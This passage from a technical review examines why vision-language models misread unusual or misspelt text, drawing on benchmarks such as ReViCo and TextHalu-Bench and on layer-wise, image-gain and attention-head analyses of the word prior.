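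Ten native readers per language recognised everything. In English, the best model score was about 20%, from GPT-5 with its better prompt. In Chinese, the best score for complete idioms was 5.2%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Models recognised "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts but never recognised "hardware".

These errors arose early, when the models had to separate one set of strokes from another. They can't come from replacing odd text with an expected word, because the correct answer is an expected word. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of what they could know about how letters and characters fit together. This is consistent with the other experiments if knowledge of words helps only when the visual tokens already suggest a few candidates.

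The English prompts may have lowered the scores somewhat. The more detailed one told models that the two halves had been "diagonally fused together", which isn't what the pictures show, and neither prompt mentioned the colours. The researchers also told the models to answer without thinking. The gap to 100% is too large for these details to explain fully, but a model told about the two colours might do much better.

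### Finding real spelling mistakes

Photographs of real signs with spelling mistakes can test models without any image editing. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, introduced ReViCo, a benchmark of such photographs. In August 2026, a larger team extended the study in *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,229 images, 730 in Chinese and 499 in English. Volunteers searched the web for images with mistakes and added images without mistakes from existing datasets, including TextVQA's test set. One English example is a cardboard sign on a bicycle that reads "SEAL" instead of "SALE".

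A model has to decide whether an image contains a mistake, then name the wrong word and correct it. If the word prior makes the model read "SEAL" as "SALE", it will report no mistake.

The table shows results from the August 2026 study. Precision is the share of flagged images that contained a mistake, and recall is the share of images with mistakes that the model flagged. The last column is the F1 score for correcting individual words or Chinese characters.

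| Model | Detection, precision (%) | Detection, recall (%) | Correction, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 48.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.7 | 77.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 88.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7 | 97.4 | 80.1 |
| Seed-2.0 (ByteDance) | 85.9 | 95.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-4o was almost always right when it reported a mistake, but it missed more than half of the mistakes. GPT-5.4 noticed more mistakes but was no better at correcting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed-2.0 did much better, so by 2026 performance on this task differed widely even among leading models.

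A model that misses a mistake may have misread the word, or it may have read the word correctly but failed to detect the mistake. "SEAL" is a real word, and only the bicycle makes it look like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues partly separated these two explanations by giving language models a perfect transcription without the picture. The best correction score was 31.7, from Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 35.1 with the picture and no transcription. Perfect reading was not enough because the volunteers had deliberately chosen mistakes that can't be resolved without the scene.

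Liang and Zhang's earlier study suggests that models also had trouble noticing mistakes. Asking models to write out all the text before looking for mistakes raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's correction score from 33.1 to 45.0. A model that silently corrected every mistake while reading would not have gained from this. The smallest models got worse, perhaps because their transcriptions contained too many errors.

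### Is altered text a fair test?

Number plates, serial numbers, prices and many surnames are common kinds of text that can't be guessed from knowledge of the language. Edited photographs are a less realistic test of reading, because few signs say "MMOTEL" and a model that corrects odd spellings will usually be right. TextHalu-Bench avoids this problem best, because its samples come from existing collections of real photographs, including number plates and part markings. ReViCo also uses real text, but its volunteers looked for mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are.

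The harm from correcting text also depends on what the text is. Reading "MMOTEL" as "motel" does no harm to someone looking for a place to sleep, but a model that "corrects" a part number gives the wrong answer.

Unfamiliar strings may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the word prior. A common word is often a single token, while "qUtjpy" takes several, and the model can go wrong at each token. Random capitals add difficulty, since "o" and "O" differ mainly in size. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that their shuffled text differs from what models have trained on, so the gap does not fully measure dependence on language.

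PaddleOCR-v5 scored 89.5% on random letters, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, that the letters were illegible. The *MonkeyOCRv2* experiment answers part of the rest. Its model read shuffled text almost perfectly at full resolution, so its language model could write such strings when the image was good. The gap grew to 29.3 points at lower resolution, and because lowering the resolution doesn't make a string harder to spell, the added difficulty must involve the loss of visual detail. But the encoder's training data included random combinations of characters, and models without such training may find these strings hard even in sharp images.

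Liang and colleagues could have checked this by giving each system's language model the random strings as typed text and asking it to copy them, since any errors would then have nothing to do with vision. They report no such check, so some of the losses of 40 to 60 points may come from difficulty writing the strings out.

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, training on altered text should help. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with about 10,000 images in which an editing program had inserted, deleted or replaced letters. The training raised the TextHalu-Bench score of the small model Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 47.5 and that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 48.3 to 49.1. Asking the models to check their answers against the image again helped even less. But the training made only one pass through the images, so the small gains are weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main problem.

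People also repair misspellings as they read, so they can miss them. In the August 2026 ReViCo study, two native speakers judged 200 images and were right about 94.5% of them. They fully corrected 82 of the 100 images that contained mistakes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in that comparison, corrected 57. On the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed-2.0 corrected about 7 or 8 percentage points more of the images with mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the gap between models and people has probably narrowed.

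These people knew they were looking for mistakes. Someone who only glanced at the edited sign might well say it reads "motel", but none of these studies tested that. People scored 96.8 on TextHalu-Bench, which shows that they can read exactly what is there when the task calls for it. The models were also told to report the text or find the mistakes, and most of them did much worse.

The last objection is that expectation helps models read blurred words. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, the model without the redrawing objective read 84.7% of ordinary text and 55.4% of shuffled text at the lowest resolution, so familiar language raised accuracy by about 29 points. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, similarly tested eleven open models on pictures that contradicted their expectations. Blurring the pictures made the models rely less on what they saw, whether the expectation was strong or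 weak.

This also affects how to interpret the DeepSeek-OCR results. The pages were sharp to a person, but in tiny mode the model received so few visual tokens that its input was in effect a blurred page. Writing "already" for "ayreadl" may have been its best guess from poor evidence, in which case the compression caused the error. The same could be true of any model that shrinks its input. TextHalu-Bench is open to the same objection because its designers favoured hidden and low-contrast text.

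The LinguDistill comparison is the hardest to explain by a lack of visual detail. Both models received the same visual tokens for the same pictures, and the one trained without the teacher read strings such as "PEAEC" correctly. The tokens therefore contained enough detail to spell the string, but the model trained with the teacher wrote "peace".

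## How a model weighs the image against the word it expects

In the nanoVLM experiment by Irawan and colleagues, the version trained with a text-only teacher failed 11 of the 50 OCRBench items that consist of meaningless strings, while the version without a teacher failed 4. The answers alone don't explain the difference, because a model that never picked up the odd spelling gives the same output as one that picked it up and then wrote a more likely word.

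To separate these cases, researchers study how the model gets from the visual tokens to its answer. They compare the probabilities of the right and wrong words at each layer of the network, measure how much the image changes a word's probability, or alter part of the picture or the network and see how the answer changes.

### Right and wrong words, layer by layer

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each layer updates a vector for every token, called the hidden state. After the last layer, an output head turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also apply the output head to the hidden state from an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, to estimate which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

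Liu and colleagues did this for wrong answers. They took the first token at which an answer departed from the reference and computed a hallucination score for each layer ℓ:

S(ℓ) = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(right))

P(wrong) is the layer's probability for the token the model wrote, and P(right) is its probability for the token the model should have written. If a layer gives 0.3 to the token that starts "MOTEL" and 0.1 to the one that starts "MMOTEL", its score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The score varied from layer to layer, and some middle layers gave the right token the higher probability although the model went on to write the wrong one.

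They then measured attention, the weights that set how much information each token takes from every other token. Their text-region attention score, A(ℓ), is the share of attention on visual tokens that goes to those covering text. If a sign covers 50 of 1,000 visual tokens and attention is spread evenly across them all, A(ℓ) is 0.05.

Layers with more attention on the text tended to have lower hallucination scores. On TextVQA, the rank correlation between attention on the text and hallucination score was −0.74 for Mini-Monkey and −0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). On OCRBench and ST-VQA, it was between −0.68 and −0.80.

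Liu and colleagues suggest that the attention causes the difference, but a correlation across layers can't establish this, because depth could produce both patterns. If middle layers mostly gather information from the picture and late layers mostly choose a fluent next word, the two scores will move in opposite directions even if attention to the text has no effect on the choice. The attention score also covers only attention between visual tokens, not attention from the position where the model writes its answer. Because S is a ratio, a layer that gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 also scores 0.75, although it hardly predicts either.

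The logit lens can miss information too. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) blocked attention from the question and answer to the relevant part of the image, layer by layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer drew on that part between layers 14 and 30, but the logit lens could decode the words in the image only from layer 24. By the paper's estimate, the answer gets 81% of what it takes from the image before the characters are decodable as words. A layer's hallucination score may therefore reflect little of the evidence that the layer supplies.

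Liu and colleagues also turned their finding into a correction that needs no further training:

1. It estimates where the text is. It takes the 128 visual tokens that get the most attention from the question in the last layer, then drops those whose attention hardly changes between the first and last layers, since these are usually background.
2. It picks the layer with the most attention on those regions.
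3. It blends that layer's hidden state into the last one, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, before the output head computes the probabilities.

The correction raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on TextHalu-Bench, the benchmark of hard-to-guess text, by 5.5 points, from 48.3 to 53.8, closing about 11% of the gap to human readers. On TextVQA, its score rose 1.2 points, from 79.1 to 80.3, or about 60 more correct answers on the validation set. Mini-Monkey gained 4.1 points on TextHalu-Bench and 0.9 on TextVQA, while LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 and 0.2. The method increases answering time by about a third.

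The correction changes the network, so it is better evidence about causes than the correlation, but it isn't conclusive. Liu and colleagues report that blending in a randomly chosen middle layer also reduced hallucination, although it lowered the score on ST-VQA. Some of the benefit may come from using any middle layer, whether or not it attends strongly to the text. They also chose the weight of 0.1 using the same benchmarks, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new data.

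### Image gain

*Reading or Guessing?*, the study of ancient Greek editions, also covers Arabic books and measures how much each token in a transcription depends on the page. The model first transcribes the page as usual. The researchers then run the same transcription through it twice, once with the image and once without, and compute the image gain of each token t:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

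In both runs, the model also receives the part of the transcription before t. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.6 without it. With natural logarithms, its gain is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.4, which is small because the preceding text already made the token likely. If the probability without the image is instead 0.001, the gain is about 6.8, because the image makes the token 900 times as probable. A token that the image makes less probable has a negative gain.

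Image gain doesn't show whether a token is right. After "mot", the letters "el" have a small gain even when the sign is clear, and a misread letter can have a large one. The measure is most useful for wrong words. If a wrong word has a small gain, the model would probably have written it without the image, which points to the word prior. If the gain is large, the model probably misread the image.

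### Ancient Greek and Arabic pages

The study compared five vision-language models with two conventional OCR systems, Kraken and Tesseract. On scans of real books, neither type was always better. Kraken, which had been trained on similar editions, had a median character error rate of 4.1% in Greek, the same as the best vision-language model, and 3.1% in Arabic, well ahead of all five. Tesseract did worse than most of the vision-language models, with rates of 7.5% in Greek and 24.6% in Arabic.

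When vision-language models got the letters of a word wrong, the result was another real word 27.2% of the time in Greek and 44.5% in Arabic, compared with 17.1% and 21.9% for Kraken and 21.2% and 34.3% for Tesseract. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating the same word or added formatting code that was not on the page.

The researchers then rendered clean pages with altered text, so they knew exactly what each page showed. Changing the order of the words raised the median error rate by at most 1.65 percentage points, while scrambling the letters raised it much more. The table shows the median rise in character error rate, in percentage points, under the most severe scrambling.

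| System | Type | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Conventional | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | Vision-language | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Vision-language | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Vision-language | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 42.45 | 26.24 |

Every vision-language model lost more accuracy than either conventional system in both languages. According to the paper, the models may have been correcting the text, or they may handle unfamiliar sequences of letters badly.

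Image gain gives some evidence on this question, although the researchers could compute it for only three models. Scrambled Greek hurt olmOCR-2-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B almost equally. On the real Greek scans, however, the image made the median token in olmOCR's wrong words about 1.2 times as probable (a gain of 0.17), and the median token in Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words about 7 times as probable (a gain of 1.97). So olmOCR often wrote words it would have expected anyway, while Qwen3-VL-8B more often misread the page.

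The paper's main statistical test compares wrong words with smaller slips, such as a wrong accent, on the same page. Wrong words had a gain 0.31 lower than slips for olmOCR and 0.68 higher for Qwen3-VL-8B, with no clear difference for Qwen3-VL-2B. In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than slips for all three models, so Qwen3-VL-8B's pattern in Greek did not carry over.

The study also tested ways to make models rely more on the image or to clean up their output. The table shows how four of these methods changed the median character error rate of the two Qwen models, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements. The researchers scored Greek by the page and Arabic by the line, so only the direction of a change is comparable between the languages.

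| Remedy | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only characters of the right script | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| VCD: contrast with a noisy copy of the image | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| M3ID: contrast with no image | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| Correction by a language model without the image | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

M3ID helped both models in Greek and harmed both in Arabic, while VCD helped only in Arabic. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. A method that works on English signs could also fail on another script.

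M3ID is closely related to image gain. In effect, it ranks the candidates for the next token by

log p(t | image, prompt) + w × gain(t)

where w is a weight. Suppose a model looking at the "MMOTEL" sign gives "MOTEL" a probability of 0.6 and "MMOTEL" 0.4, and without the picture gives them 0.3 and 0.001. (For simplicity, this treats each as a single token.) The gains are about 0.7 and 6.0. With w = 0.5, "MMOTEL" scores 2.1 and "MOTEL" −0.2, so the model writes the letters on the sign.

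In the study, however, w is only about 0.02 at the first token, so "MOTEL" still has the highest score, and w doesn't reach 0.5 until after about 20 tokens. Most TextVQA answers are so short that M3ID with these settings would hardly affect them.

### Changing the picture and the network

Vankadaru and DuTell tested cause more directly, using pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Their main measure is the margin, which is the model's score for the answer that the picture supports minus its score for the expected answer. On clear pictures, the eleven open models gave the answer that the picture supports 64 to 82% of the time.

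They described the choice with a simple equation:

log-odds of the picture's answer = a log τ − b π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the picture, π is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the picture, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. For a blur of width σ, the clarity is 1 / (1 + σ²). Both τ and π had a clear effect on ten of the eleven models. For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31, so a blur of width 3 would lower a 73% chance of giving the picture's answer to about 57%. Its b is 0.22, so a one-unit increase in π lowers the odds of that answer by about a fifth.

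Together the two cues explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so they can't predict whether a model will give the picture's answer in a given case.

To find where the picture affects the answer, the researchers ran each model on the original picture but replaced the values in some layers with those the model computed from a grayscale copy. When this lowered the margin as much as the grayscale picture itself did, the evidence must have passed through the replaced values. The evidence was in the visual tokens in early layers, then moved to the position where the model writes its answer between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

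Each layer calculates attention several times in parallel, and each calculation is called an attention head. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the answer shown in the picture. Replacing these heads' output with its average value reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that matched the picture, in models from seven of the eight architectures. Amplifying the same heads recovered the picture's answer in only 12 to 33% of the cases where the model had given the expected one. On a second set of pictures, amplifying them worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models.

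These results concern objects, colours and sizes, not writing. The expected answer also comes from the statement the model has to complete, so it is closer to the question prior than to the word prior. The study shows how a model can ignore clear visual evidence, but its figures may not apply to misspelt signs.

### Attention heads that carry text

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that models use to read. They turned long passages into pictures, hid a passkey or a sentence in them and asked models to find it. A head scored a hit when the model wrote a correct token and the head's strongest attention fell on the part of the picture that showed the answer. They called the heads with enough hits OCR heads. They used a similar method to find the heads that copy from typed text.

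They then switched off 20 heads of each kind in Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives F1 scores on DocVQA and on Natural Questions, which uses typed text.

| Heads switched off | DocVQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| 20 text-copying heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |

Baek and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct. But their overlap score for this model, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.347. At that score, two groups of equal size would share about half their heads. Switching off the text-copying heads also lowered the DocVQA score by 9 points.

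*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later found more overlap when two small Qwen models transcribed whole passages, tables and formulas. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 heads for reading from pictures were also in the top 20 for copying typed text. The difference from the 2025 result may come from the task, the smaller models or the counting method.

Huangfu and colleagues also made pairs of pictures that differed in a single character. For the heads that do both jobs, they replaced what each head took from that character with what it took from the character in the other picture. This shifted the model's scores strongly towards the other character, but never enough to change its answer. Making the same replacement elsewhere in the picture had almost no effect, so the heads carry information about which character is printed.

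In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of the top 10% of these heads with its average in four models, which could then no longer transcribe words printed over photographs. When the researchers pointed the same heads at a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers", so the heads seem to put into words whatever the visual tokens contain, not only printed text. This might favour familiar words, but the experiment used only English words that are single tokens, so it doesn't show how the heads handle a string like "PEAEC".

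In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) removed text information directly from the hidden states. They compared the hidden states for photographs with those for copies with the writing erased, found the main directions in which the two differed, and deleted those directions while the model answered. Accuracy on questions about text in first-person photographs fell by 44 to 75 points in the four models for which they report the full comparison.

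The effect sometimes extended beyond text. In Qwen3-VL-4B, counting improved from 91.4% to 95.7% and scores on general questions hardly changed. In InternVL3.5-4B, accuracy on spatial questions fell from 69.2% to 25.0%, so that model seems to mix text information with other visual information.

### Common results and TextVQA

Weakening the picture's influence is much easier than strengthening it. Switching off 20 OCR heads lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's DocVQA score by 16.6 points, but when Baek and colleagues redirected wasted attention in four of these heads to other tokens, the score rose by only 0.3 points. Amplifying heads made the model follow the picture in at most a third of the cases where it had overridden it, and the remedies for Greek and Arabic worked in only one of the two scripts.

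One likely reason is that strengthening a signal doesn't add information to it. Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening an object in an already clear picture didn't help, but restoring the object in a blurred picture raised accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points. For small or blurred text, better resolution may therefore help more than any change to the attention.

Another approach is to have the model transcribe the text before it answers. *VLMs Read Aloud* reports that a model scored 6.1 points higher when given its own transcript than when given 200 filler dots. But if the model has already misread a word as "MOTEL" in the transcript, this would only carry the error into the answer.

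The studies agree less about where in the network the text enters. Steinberg and Gal found the strongest effect on scene text about halfway through the layers in the Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but within the first quarter in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B, probably because those two models receive all their visual information at the first layer.

Of these studies, only Liu and colleagues' reports results on TextVQA itself, for both the layer correlations and the correction. Steinberg and Gal used OCRBench, which includes some TextVQA questions. The others used documents, book scans, rendered words or pictures of unexpected objects. Because the layer analysis covers only wrong answers, it can't show how many of a model's correct TextVQA answers depended on the picture.

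Image gain could help show this, because it can be measured on right answers as well as wrong ones. It could also partly separate the two priors. Without the image, the probability of an answer's first token depends only on the question, so a small gain on that token would suggest the question prior, as with "new york" for a question about a city. The probability of each later token also depends on the letters already written, so a small gain on the "ola" in "crayola" would show only that the start of the word had made the rest predictable.
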